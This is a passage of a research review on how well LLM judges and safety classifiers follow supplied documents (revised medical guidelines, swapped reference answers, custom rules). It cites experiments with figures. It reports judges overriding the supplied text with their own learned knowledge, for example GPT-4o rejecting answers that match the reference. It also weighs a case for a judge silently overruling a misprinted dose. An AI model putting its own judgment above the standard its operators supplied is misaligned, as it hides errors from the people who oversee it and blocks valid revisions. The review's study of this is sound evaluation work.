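$R$ is only informative alongside $S$. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has a perfect $R$ of 1 but an $S$ of 0, and a judge that never changes its verdict has the reverse. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible, so one value can't be inferred from the other. Averaging them doesn't help, because both of these useless judges average 0.5.

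The task in their experiment was to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The harmless edits changed the formatting, word order or level of formality. The meaningful ones made the claim broader or more confident, for instance by changing "some" to "all" or deleting "may". Three people who didn't know which version had been edited decided whether the edited version claimed more than the evidence supported.

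Seven judges gave graded scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts with a cut-off. Changing the cut-off can raise $R$ at the expense of $S$, so they compared the judges at cut-offs that kept $S$ at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after about 95 percent of the harmless edits ($S$ = 0.945) but changed them after only 32 percent of the edits that should have changed them ($R$ = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093.

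All seven judges detected edits that made a claim broader more often than edits that made it more confident, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. Sensitivity was lowest, at 0.210, when the edit deleted a hedge such as "may". Guideline revisions are often this small, as when "offer aspirin" becomes "consider offering aspirin". But these figures don't measure how well judges follow documents, because a judge might miss a deleted "may" in an answer and still detect it in a rule that it has to apply.

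A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. This should raise $S$, but there is no reason to expect it to raise $R$, since a judge that ignores an edit will ignore it on every run. Chen and colleagues planned to test this prediction but haven't yet.

### Other explanations for a result

A low flip rate may mean only that the judge is weak. A small model that misreads long documents will fail swap tests even on subjects where it has no prior. To distinguish weakness from reversion to the prior, Lee and colleagues ran a control on questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, using the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap almost disappeared, so the judges could carry out the comparison when the reference agreed with their own answer. For guidelines, a developer can compare the same judge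 on edits that agree with its prior and edits of similar difficulty that contradict it.

Some verdicts change even when the document stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated pairwise comparisons for 29 tasks at temperature 1.0, which makes a model's output fairly random. For both judges tested, about 14 percent of the verdicts changed on average, and for one judge on one reasoning task, 56 percent did. If repetition alone changes 14 percent of a judge's verdicts and swapping the document changes 20 percent, the new text may have caused only a few of those changes.

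Running the judge twice with the original document shows how much its scores vary from noise alone. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses this baseline to measure the effect of reversing a scoring scale. On one set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B's agreement was 0.977 between two runs with the normal scale and 0.808 between the normal and reversed scales, a drop of 0.169 that noise doesn't explain.

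Harmless edits provide a similar check for noise. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge in the study by Chen and colleagues, repeated its grade on only 41 percent of items, even at temperature 0. But its verdicts changed after just 8 percent of the harmless edits, so noise probably accounts for little of its $R$ of 0.561.

Faulty edits to the criteria can make a good judge look bad. For example, a model might reverse "Mentions that aspirin can cause bleeding" to "States that aspirin does not cause bleeding". An answer that never mentions bleeding fails both versions, so a good judge shouldn't change its verdict, even though the test expects it to. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* checked its reversed criteria by hand but only qualitatively, so it's unclear how many had this fault.

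Chen and colleagues found many such problems in their own material. The annotators confirmed only 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict. With the other 42 included, a perfect judge would have reached an $R$ of about 0.85. Some supposedly harmless edits also went wrong. A model told to pad sentences added phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim. Changing the instructions three times didn't stop this, but a program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases mostly did.

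Having another model filter the edits can introduce the opposite error. In an early version of the study, a model had to confirm that each edit made the claim stronger. In one check, it rejected all 12 edits that made claims more confident, writing in its notes that the wording had changed but that the change didn't matter. A test filtered this way would contain only edits that models recognize as strengthening a claim, so the judges would look better than they are.

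A judge can also correctly reject an outdated answer for a reason unrelated to the revision. Under the 2022 aspirin edition, for example, it might fail Answer A for not mentioning the cost of treatment. Shah and colleagues therefore required the judge to name the replacement as its reason. In their pilot, which supplied only the citation, Gemini objected to all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for just 11. In the main test, which supplied both texts, it objected to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current document, but never on the grounds that the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have inflated both its catches and its false alarms.

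The judge's stated reason can disqualify a verdict, but it can't prove that the passage determined the verdict, as the guard that cited the right policies shows. To prove that, the developer still has to swap the passage, and do so in enough cases. With 24 pairs, as in Shah and colleagues' test, at least six verdicts have to change, all in the same direction, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

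## When the document contradicts facts the judge has learned

A judge that has learned one answer to a question may stick to it when the document gives another. Lee and colleagues tested for this in three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models. They took questions from four public datasets, NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (questions about subjects of varying fame), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time).

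They replaced the reference answers in two ways. A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same set, for example changing the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of. They kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen judges marked it wrong. GPT-4o then wrote a sentence-long answer to match each reference.

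The grading should be easy. If the reference says 126 and the answer says 126, the answer is correct under the judge's instructions. With random swaps, accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | NQ-Open, original → swapped | SciQ, original → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 → 59.2% | 98.5 → 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.5 → 69.7% | 98.6 → 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7 → 91.5% | 99.0 → 85.2% |
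| GPT-5 | 98.4 → 95.7% | 97.6 → 95.3% |

An accuracy of about 50 percent looks like guessing, but GPT-4o wasn't guessing. The next table gives the share of answers that each judge accepted on SciQ after a random swap:

| Judge | Answer matches the new reference (should accept) | Answer matches the old reference (should reject) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
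| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and what the model had learned. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the old answer more often than the new one. The small reasoning model accepted most answers that matched either the old or the new one.

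These errors would have different effects in training. GPT-4o would usually give the old and new answers the same low score, so training on its scores would do little to change the model's answers. Training on Qwen-2.5-72B's scores would push the model toward the old answer. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a developer should look at the two kinds of error separately.

### What makes a judge resist the text

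The accuracy gap nearly disappeared in the control that used each judge's own answer as the swapped reference, which suggests that prior knowledge caused the gap. But disagreement alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause errors. If it were, the judges would have done worse with the original references, which contradict their own answers, than with the swapped ones. They did about equally well with both. For example, when asked for a word that means separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the original reference was "separationism". A judge that prefers one of these words can easily accept the other, which may explain the result.

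The size of the contradiction seems to matter. When Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with very famous ones, every judge did worse than with obscure ones. If the question asks for a goalkeeper and the reference says Elizabeth II, the reference contradicts what the judge has learned about her. The judge has learned less about obscure people, so there is less to contradict. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models have probably learned less firmly.

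Larger models didn't reliably do better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5 7B, 30.4 for the 32B model and 24.2 for the 72B model. A larger model may follow instructions better, but it has also learned more facts that the reference can contradict.

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. These are the gaps on SciQ, in points:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
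|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times, then take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Asking for reasoning improved the judge's verdicts when the reference was plausible but worsened them when it was absurd. To see why, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o explicitly overrode the reference with its own knowledge. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the correct answer was Shere Khan and rejected an answer that matched the reference.

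Reasoning doesn't have this effect on every model. The reasoning versions of Qwen-3 handled random swaps much better than the ordinary versions. They differ from GPT-4o in training as well as in the text they write before a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show what made them better.

Developers still instruct judges to rely only on the document, although this kind of instruction helped only partly. The judge prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks medical claims against quotes from clinical guidelines, allows only the quote as support and forbids outside knowledge. On SciQ, a similar instruction removed about 30 percent of GPT-4o's gap for random swaps and less than a tenth for plausible ones. Such instructions may work better with newer judges, but a developer would have to run a swap test to find out.

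### From swapped names to revised guidelines

GPT-5, the newest judge in this experiment, lost no more than 2.8 points of accuracy on any of the four sets. The best current judges can therefore probably match an answer to a contradictory reference, but one model's result doesn't establish this for others, and there appears to be no published repeat with models released in 2026. Developers often choose smaller, cheaper judges for training because they need so many scores.

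Swapping the reference answer for an absurd name, such as Elizabeth II, is also a poor model of a guideline revision. A new guideline may halve a dose or move an age limit, which is a more plausible change. It also includes reasons, whereas the swapped reference only states an answer. Both differences should make a guideline easier for a judge to accept. The plausible swaps are a closer comparison, and with those GPT-5 lost at most 1.3 points, while GPT-4o still lost between 8 and 22.

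Guidelines are also harder for other reasons. Lee and colleagues' judges only had to compare an answer with a reference, but a judge given the aspirin recommendation has to work out whether it applies to the patient. The judge can fall back on what it learned in training at any step, for example by applying a remembered age limit of 50 after reading one of 60. It is also unclear whether medical recommendations count as fast-changing facts, since a model may have learned a recommendation that stood for ten years as well as it learned school science.

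A more direct test would give judges two real editions of a clinical guideline or regulation and have them score the same answers under both. No published study appears to have done this. The closest work tests models' recall of each edition by having them answer questions themselves.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 721 differences between older and newer editions of clinical guidelines. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question that offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Without a guideline to read, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time and the outdated one 15.1 percent. Llama-3.1-8B chose the current one 54.9 percent of the time and the outdated one 25.3 percent.

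The models were even less accurate on questions about what earlier editions of a guideline had recommended. Their accuracy on these questions was 25 to 54 percent of their accuracy on the current edition. A judge may therefore also apply a newer rule than the one in the document it is given. For example, when it checks advice from 2021 against the 2016 edition of the aspirin guideline, it may penalize the advice for breaking the 2022 rule.

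Guan and colleagues also asked models whether each recommendation was valid in every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that had learned the history correctly would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so for 3.6 percent of the guidelines tested, and its answers followed no consistent pattern for 78.2 percent. A judge that has learned the history this poorly may detect that a document contradicts what it learned, but it can't determine which of the two is out of date.

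Search tools were of limited help. With one set of tools, GPT-5's accuracy on older editions rose from 37.7 to 51.9 percent. In one failure, the tools retrieved the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to the conflict between the sources.

### Superseded cancer guidelines

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of outdated knowledge in much newer models. For the paper, experts compared MedGUIDE, the cancer questions on which Bhatt and Zitnik tested their training method, with the latest guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centers. The guideline for the most common liver cancer gets one to three updates a year, and 92.2 percent of the questions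 on that cancer still agreed with it. The guideline for the most common lung cancer has four to six versions a year, and only 43.8 percent of the questions on that cancer still agreed with it.

On those lung cancer questions, GPT-5.4 nonetheless gave the old key's answer 82.1 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.1 percent. Even if GPT-5.4 matched the key on every question that is still valid, it must have given an outdated answer on at least 38.3 percent of the full set, or about two thirds of the questions whose old answers no longer agree with the guideline.

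This result shows that high scores on an old medical test can partly reflect outdated knowledge. A developer who chooses a judge by such a score may pick the one most likely to stick to the old guideline. The result doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 would recommend the old treatment to a patient. A multiple-choice question from an earlier year may not offer the current treatment, which would leave the old answer as the best option. The questions may also have been in the models' training data.

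Huang and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained Qwen3-4B on current NCCN recommendations. The most successful training format raised its accuracy on current cancer staging from 57.6 to 64.8 percent and lowered its agreement with the old lung cancer answers from 32.7 to 23.2 percent. Adding retrieved text to the prompt without changing the weights raised staging accuracy only to 59.6 percent. That figure doesn't show whether the search missed the right passage or the model failed to use it.

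The 721 differences that Guan and colleagues collected could support a swap test for judges. For each difference, a developer would write one answer that follows the old edition and one that follows the new, then have the judge score both under each edition. This would produce 2,884 scores on real revisions. Someone would first have to check the differences by hand, since language models extracted and verified them.

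### The case for overruling a document

In all these tests, a judge that rejects the supplied text counts as wrong, so GPT-5 earned its high score in the swap test by approving false answers. Someone might reasonably object that a judge should refuse to do that, especially in medicine.

Suppose a hospital's new protocol tells patients to take 810 mg of aspirin a day after a heart attack. The number is a typo for 81 mg, a common low dose in the United States. A judge that follows the text prefers an answer recommending 810 mg to one recommending 81 mg. If its scores are used for training, the trained model learns to recommend ten times the intended dose.

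There is a good argument for overruling the text here. The document is supposed to state the hospital's standard, which is 81 mg, so a judge that rewards 81 mg applies the standard more faithfully than one that rewards the mistyped 810 mg. A competent nurse wouldn't give a patient 810 mg just because it was written on a form. The error is also more harmful in training, where it can affect every later conversation about the drug.

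The argument against letting the judge overrule the document is that it can't distinguish a misprint from a valid revision just by comparing the text with what it has learned. The number 810 differs from what it has learned, but so do many valid revisions. To a judge trained on the 2016 aspirin edition, the 2022 advice not to start aspirin at 60 or older could also look like an error. If the judge overrules whatever conflicts with its training, it will block the revisions that the developer most needs it to adopt.

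Silent correction also leaves the misprint in place. The judge gives sensible scores, so nobody has a reason to check the protocol, and the hospital's staff and other software continue to read 810. If the judge follows the text instead, the strange results at least point to a line that someone can correct.

How often each situation occurs should affect the choice. Let $e$ be the number of passages with an error and $v$ the number of valid revisions that contradict the judge's knowledge. Suppose the judge overrules a share $h$ of the errors and a share $f$ of the valid revisions. If obeying an error does harm $C_e$ and overruling a valid revision does harm $C_v$, overruling is worthwhile when

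$$h\,e\,C_e > f\,v\,C_v$$

Suppose a library has one misprint and 50 surprising but valid revisions. A judge that overrules every contradiction ($h = f = 1$) does more good than harm only if the misprint is more than 50 times as harmful as a blocked revision. If the judge overrules 90 percent of errors and only 10 percent of valid revisions, the threshold falls to about 5.6 times. A misprint that calls for a tenfold overdose might well be that harmful, but a misprinted appointment interval probably wouldn't be.

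A document can also be wrong for a patient even when it has no misprint. *Position* (2026), which criticizes medical AI for neglecting treatment outcomes, gives an example from OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. The service's guideline-based answer recommended raising a patient's dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, when the dose should have been lowered. The answer missed a prescribing cascade, in which one drug's side effect leads a doctor to prescribe another drug.

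A judge that penalized this answer would have protected the patient. But if the guideline really called for the higher dose, the judge would be replacing the hospital's standard with its own medical opinion. That is harder to justify than correcting a typing error, because the hospital supplied the guideline so that the judge wouldn't decide such questions itself. If the guideline allows exceptions for drug side effects, the judge can apply one and still follow the text.

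### Plausible errors in legal texts

To overrule the document, a model must also notice the error. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, for instance whether one act repeals or extends another. Models answered with no legal text, with the real texts and with altered ones. The altered texts had different effective dates, exceptions or relations between provisions, which implied a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to discount text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

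They ran the same comparison on medical exam questions, with generated background passages in place of legal texts. The table shows the accuracy of two models:

| Model and subject | No text | Supporting text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, law | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, law | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, medicine | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medicine | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

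Guessing among four options would give 25 percent accuracy, so the altered legal texts led both models to specific wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues caused much of the loss in accuracy by altering only a fifth of the text, which lowered the smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, from 88.4 percent on law with the real text to 35.7 percent.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, where they have more knowledge of their own. The two GPT-OSS models fit this pattern, but Gemini fits it only slightly, and all four smaller models from other families scored lower on the altered medical texts than on the legal ones. Evidently, a model with good medical knowledge won't always use it to resist a misleading text.

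These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that reads documents should defer to the text in the same way when the alteration is a real amendment. If Parliament moves an effective date, the judge should change its verdict, even though it learned the old date. Molfetta and colleagues call the same deference sycophancy because they know the altered text is false. The judges in the study by Shah and colleagues deferred similarly when they followed an incomplete amendment record rather than the documents in their prompt.

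This result differs from the swap test, in which many judges ignored the reference, perhaps because the material was different. The legal alterations were plausible, written in official language, and concerned rules that the models knew only moderately well. The random swaps were short, often absurd, and contradicted familiar facts. Models may follow a text only when it sounds plausible, whether or not it is correct. If so, a judge could catch the 810 mg error but still accept a misprinted date and reject a valid revision that contradicts the textbooks.

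### Training a judge to doubt its rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained a judge to decide whether its rubric deserved trust. They began with 5,000 pairs of answers whose preferred answer was known. For each pair, a language model wrote sixteen rubrics, and the researchers measured how each one affected the model's own choice. The measure is the margin

$$m = \ln p(\text{preferred answer}) - \ln p(\text{other answer})$$

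where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each choice. A positive margin means it picks the preferred answer. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it makes the margin negative and lower than before.

For each pair, Kawabata and Sugawara kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric. They trained the judge with reinforcement learning to label a rubric as helpful or misleading and then pick an answer. In use, the judge discards any rubric it labels misleading and decides again without a rubric.

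The C2 paper tests its method on 300 difficult pairs, each with one rubric that GPT-5 rated good and one it rated bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10 to 90 percent, the accuracy of an ordinary reasoning judge based on Qwen3-8B fell from 73 to 52 percent, while the C2 judge's fell only from 76 to 70 percent. With a weaker base model, the C2 judge did slightly worse than the ordinary one when most rubrics were good (51 percent versus 53), possibly because it rejected useful rubrics.

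Removing the misleading examples from training lowered the Qwen3-8B version's average score on three benchmarks from 83.5 to 80.7 percent, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. A judge trained only on good rubrics sees no examples of when to disregard one.

The procedure treats a rubric as misleading if it leads the model away from the labeled answer, which is a problem when standards change. Suppose the labels date from 2021 and mark Answer A as better because it leaves the aspirin decision to the 62-year-old and the doctor. Without a rubric, the model gives Answer A a probability of 0.7, a margin of 0.85. With a rubric based on the 2022 edition, the probability falls to 0.2 and the margin to −1.39. The procedure would classify the current rubric as misleading and train the judge to discard it.

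The judge would then decide without a rubric and rely on its prior, so for this revision C2 would train the judge to revert. New labels would prevent that, but the developer would need them before the judge could be trusted with the new edition. Kawabata and Sugawara didn't test what happens when the standard changes. Their bad rubrics were vague or missed the point of the question, and a judge can recognize those faults without knowing which edition is in force.

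### When the text alone can't settle it

A judge should follow a surprising but valid revision and reject an error, but sometimes it can't tell from the text which one it has been given. Suppose a new protocol lowers a drug's maximum dose from 40 mg to 20 mg without explanation. The change may come from a new trial or a typo. The judge receives the same question $x$, answer $y$ and document $D$ in either case, so $r(x, y, D)$ is the same. Better training could improve the judge's guess about which is more likely, but it can't make the judge right in both cases.

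The judge needs more information. The rest of the document may provide it, for example if a table still lists 81 mg or the rationale covers only low doses. Otherwise, the developer could supply the previous edition, a note on what changed or a second source. If doubt remains, the judge could return a third verdict that refers the passage to a person.

Judges tend to underuse such a verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), judges checked claims against evidence and chose among "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease, so the dataset labels the claim "conflicting".

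The prompt included an explanation of when to answer "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side, and three worked examples. Four judges still picked a side on 21.3 to 48.0 percent of the 150 conflicting claims. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the newer models, did so on 29.3 percent. When the prompt only listed the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59.3 and 64.4 percent.

A high confidence score doesn't rule out this error. On the mask claim, a panel of three older judges chose "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Asking the judges separately whether the evidence had two sides worked better. When Xu did this in a new conversation, two of them recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and reported a conflict in fewer than 12 percent of the cases where picking a side had been correct.

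The conflicts in Xu's study were between pieces of evidence in the prompt, and nobody has independently confirmed the labels. A conflict between a document and facts the judge has learned may be harder to detect. Still, the results support using a separate check rather than adding an option to the scoring form. Before a new edition of the document is used, a model could read each passage and report anything that contradicts the previous edition, the rest of the document or facts the model has learned. Xu likewise recommends that a separate program decide whether to act on a judge's verdict, hold it back or send the case to a person.

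Referring passages to a reviewer, rather than answers, keeps the work manageable. In the library with one misprint and 50 surprising revisions, the reviewer would have at most 51 passages to check, even if thousands of answers depended on them. The developer can leave the affected answers out of training until the passages have been reviewed. The reviewer either corrects the passage or adds a note such as "reduced from 40 mg to 20 mg in this edition", so that the judge can follow the text without guessing.

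The check will still miss errors that look ordinary. A model would probably question 810 mg of aspirin, but an age limit misprinted as 65 instead of 60 resembles a normal revision. To catch the misprint, the reviewer would have to go through every changed number and ask the guideline's authors about any that the rationale doesn't explain.

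## When the document contradicts the judge's learned rules and scoring habits

A judge can also fail to follow a document that makes no factual claims. A publisher may ban emojis, a gaming forum may allow insults that a children's site forbids, and a company may grade answers from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. Rules like these can conflict with the judge's training, which also shapes what it treats as harmful, which writing it prefers and which numbers it gives to good work.

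The best measurements come from safety classifiers, because researchers have often deleted or exchanged their rules.

### Deleting the rule that was broken

*LPG* includes a rule-removal test that deletes only the rules a conversation violates, so the correct verdict becomes "safe." Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, correctly switched to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82 percent. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom rules, switched in only 36 percent.

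The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages cover all violations or only those the model caught with the full list. The second reading is more likely. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores imply that Qwen3-4B caught at most about 30 percent of the violations, so it couldn't have changed its verdict on 64 percent of them. Its 64 percent figure is based on relatively few conversations. The reasoning version and DynaGuard are easier to compare because they correctly flagged similar shares of all test items, about 21 and 18 percent.

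With the entire list of rules removed, all three models labeled nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6 percent. DynaGuard evidently needed some rules in its prompt before it flagged a conversation, so it wasn't simply treating certain content as forbidden. But it often didn't need the rule that the conversation broke. It may have stretched one of the remaining rules to fit, or the mere presence of a list may have made an "unsafe" verdict more likely.

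It seems odd that training for custom rules would produce the lowest figure. *LPG* argues that the training "eroded" the model's ability to reason about rules, and that DynaGuard probably overfitted to DynaBench, which its developers trained it on. This could happen if every unsafe conversation in the training data comes with a list that includes the broken rule. The model could then learn to recognize unsafe conversations without checking the list and still make no mistakes in training. Training on the same conversation with and without the rule would remove this shortcut.

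Another test in the paper supports this explanation. Rearranging the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy on a different dataset from 81.7 to 74.2 percent, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77 percent. But the paper didn't test the model that DynaGuard's developers started from, so the results don't show whether DynaGuard lost an ability during training or never had it.

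### Rules built on invented concepts

A judge can follow a familiar rule partly from memory, even when the rule is in its prompt. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, removed this help by writing policies around fictional concepts. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty:

- At the first level, a model can check each rule separately. In one conversation, a start-up wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking each time. The policy has 17 rules, and the chatbot breaks six of them.
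- The second level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make one stricter.
- The third level keeps this structure but expresses the rules in invented terms, which the policy defines. What a model has learned about privacy or fraud no longer tells it what the rules mean.

The model has to name every broken rule and no others. One of the models tested was gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released as a research preview in October 2025 for developers who want to write their own policies. Zhang and colleagues tested some models both with the whole policy and with one rule at a time, in which case they also supplied the relevant context. The table shows how often the model's list was exactly right:

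| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

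These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules. The average policy has 16 rules at the first level, 29 at the second and 33 at the third, and a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report how far the models' lists differ from the correct ones, from which the errors per rule can be roughly estimated. By that estimate, GPT-5.5 with the whole policy misjudged about 4 percent of the rules at the first two levels and between 6 and 9 percent at the third. The exceptions hardly changed its error rate per rule, but the invented concepts roughly doubled it.

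Some of that increase comes from changes other than losing the help of familiar concepts. The input at the third level is about 50 percent longer than at the second, and a different language model wrote its policies. Without a human baseline, it's also unclear how trained reviewers would perform with the fictional rules.

Wrong labels could also explain some of the errors. Language models decided by majority vote which rules a conversation broke, and experts who reviewed a random sample agreed more than 90 percent of the time. If 1 percent of the labels were wrong, and those mistakes were independent, a perfect judge would match the full list of 33 labels in 72 percent of cases.

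For gpt-oss-safeguard, most of the trouble at the second level came from handling the whole policy at once. Its score rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent when it judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant exceptions. The same change helped much less with invented concepts. Developers who use a small judge can therefore gain a lot by splitting up the policy, but this won't make the judge reliable on concepts it has never encountered.

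More reasoning helped most where memory was least useful. Setting GPT-5.5 to its highest reasoning effort instead of its lowest reduced disagreement with the correct lists by 15.7 percentage points at the third level and 3.9 points at the second, but made little difference at the first. More reasoning had a similar benefit for Qwen3-4B in the rule-removal test.

Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a prohibited statement that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or denied. At the third level, GPT-5.5 sometimes marked a conditional rule as broken instead of using it to decide whether another rule applied, although it had handled the same kind of condition correctly in ordinary language.

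### Correcting a classifier from outside

Many safety classifiers continue to apply the policy they learned in training, whatever policy the developer has written. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, add a wrapper that corrects such a classifier without changing its weights:

1. The classifier labels an exchange safe or unsafe.
2. A probe, which is a small statistical model, reads the classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that the label is wrong under the developer's policy.
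3. If the label is more likely wrong than right, the wrapper reverses it.

Each label has its own probe because a wrong "safe" label misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" label blocks something harmless. Separate probes outperformed a shared one in all 60 comparisons.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts and answers with safety labels, the wrapper raised Llama Guard 3's agreement with the new policy from 86.4 to 92.6 percent. It caught 70 percent of the violations the classifier had missed but also raised the share of harmless items blocked from 4.9 to 8.0 percent. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it caught between 29 and 81 percent of the missed violations.

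Sandoval and Topcu also tested a rule that two of the classifiers had never learned. It prohibits a chatbot from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two classifiers' detection rate was about 12 points lower for violations of this rule than for violations of the rules they had learned. With the wrapper, their detection rate for the new rule came within 1.8 points of their original rate for the learned rules.

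The probes use only the text's representation inside the classifier, so that representation must already have contained information relevant to the new rule, which the classifier didn't use in its verdict. If the same holds for judges, a judge that sticks to its old standard may still represent the features that the new one depends on.

But the wrapper doesn't read the policy when it scores. Another language model, GPT-5 nano, used the policy to label examples, and Sandoval and Topcu trained the probes on those labels. When the policy changes, the developer needs new labels and new probes. Any mistakes GPT-5 nano makes in applying the policy also end up in the probes, although its labels mostly agreed with human annotators' labels. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal state, which developers usually don't have when they use a model through a company's interface.

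### Reversed criteria and a weak judge

A judge may also fail to follow a new rule because it is bad at judging. The reversed-criteria test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used the small model Qwen2.5-7B to score HealthBench answers. Reversing a criterion changed the verdict for only 16.8 percent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent of Llama's.

A control test kept the criterion the same and changed the answer. For 493 criteria, another small model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge should have accepted the first and rejected the second:

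| Outcome | Criterion reversed, Gemma's answers | Criterion reversed, Llama's answers | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| Verdict changed in the wrong direction | not counted | not counted | 17.8% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% | 21.7% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% | 22.7% |

A judge that guessed at random would change its verdict as expected 25 percent of the time and in the wrong direction another 25 percent. Qwen2.5-7B did only somewhat better on the control test. Reliance on an old criterion can't explain this, because that test never changed the criterion. Some of the written answers may have been faulty, but most of the failures probably happened because the judge is weak.

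The results for reversed criteria also give little sign that the judge kept applying the old standard. A judge that did so would repeat its original verdict, whether "met" or "not met". Qwen2.5-7B rarely returned "met" for both versions of a criterion. Across the original and reversed criteria, 91 percent of its verdicts on Gemma's answers and 81 percent of those on Llama's were "not met".

It may tend to answer no whatever the criterion says. But some of these verdicts could be right, because an answer that never mentions a topic can fail both versions of a criterion about it. Gemma and Llama are small models too, and their answers probably left out many of the details that the criteria asked for.

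The same paper found that a classifier could predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone, with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88 percent, where guessing would give 50. The judge more often returned "not met" for criteria with words such as "not" and "fail". This doesn't prove that the wording caused the verdicts, since few answers will meet a criterion that demands an obscure detail, however it is worded. A developer can test whether wording affects the verdicts by rewording a criterion without changing its meaning and scoring the same answers again.

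### When 1 is the best score

Sometimes a new standard changes only what the numbers mean. In German schools, for instance, 1 is the best grade, and a German company might grade its chatbot's answers the same way. Most rating scales that a judge has seen in training probably use higher numbers for better answers.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested seven judges on five benchmarks, which gives 35 configurations. It kept the description of each level but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". To compare the two sets of scores, it converted each reversed score $s$ back to the usual scale:

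$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed score of 2 converts to a 4. After this conversion, a judge that follows the descriptions gives the same score with either version of the scale, apart from random variation. The audit subtracts the variation found between two normal runs.

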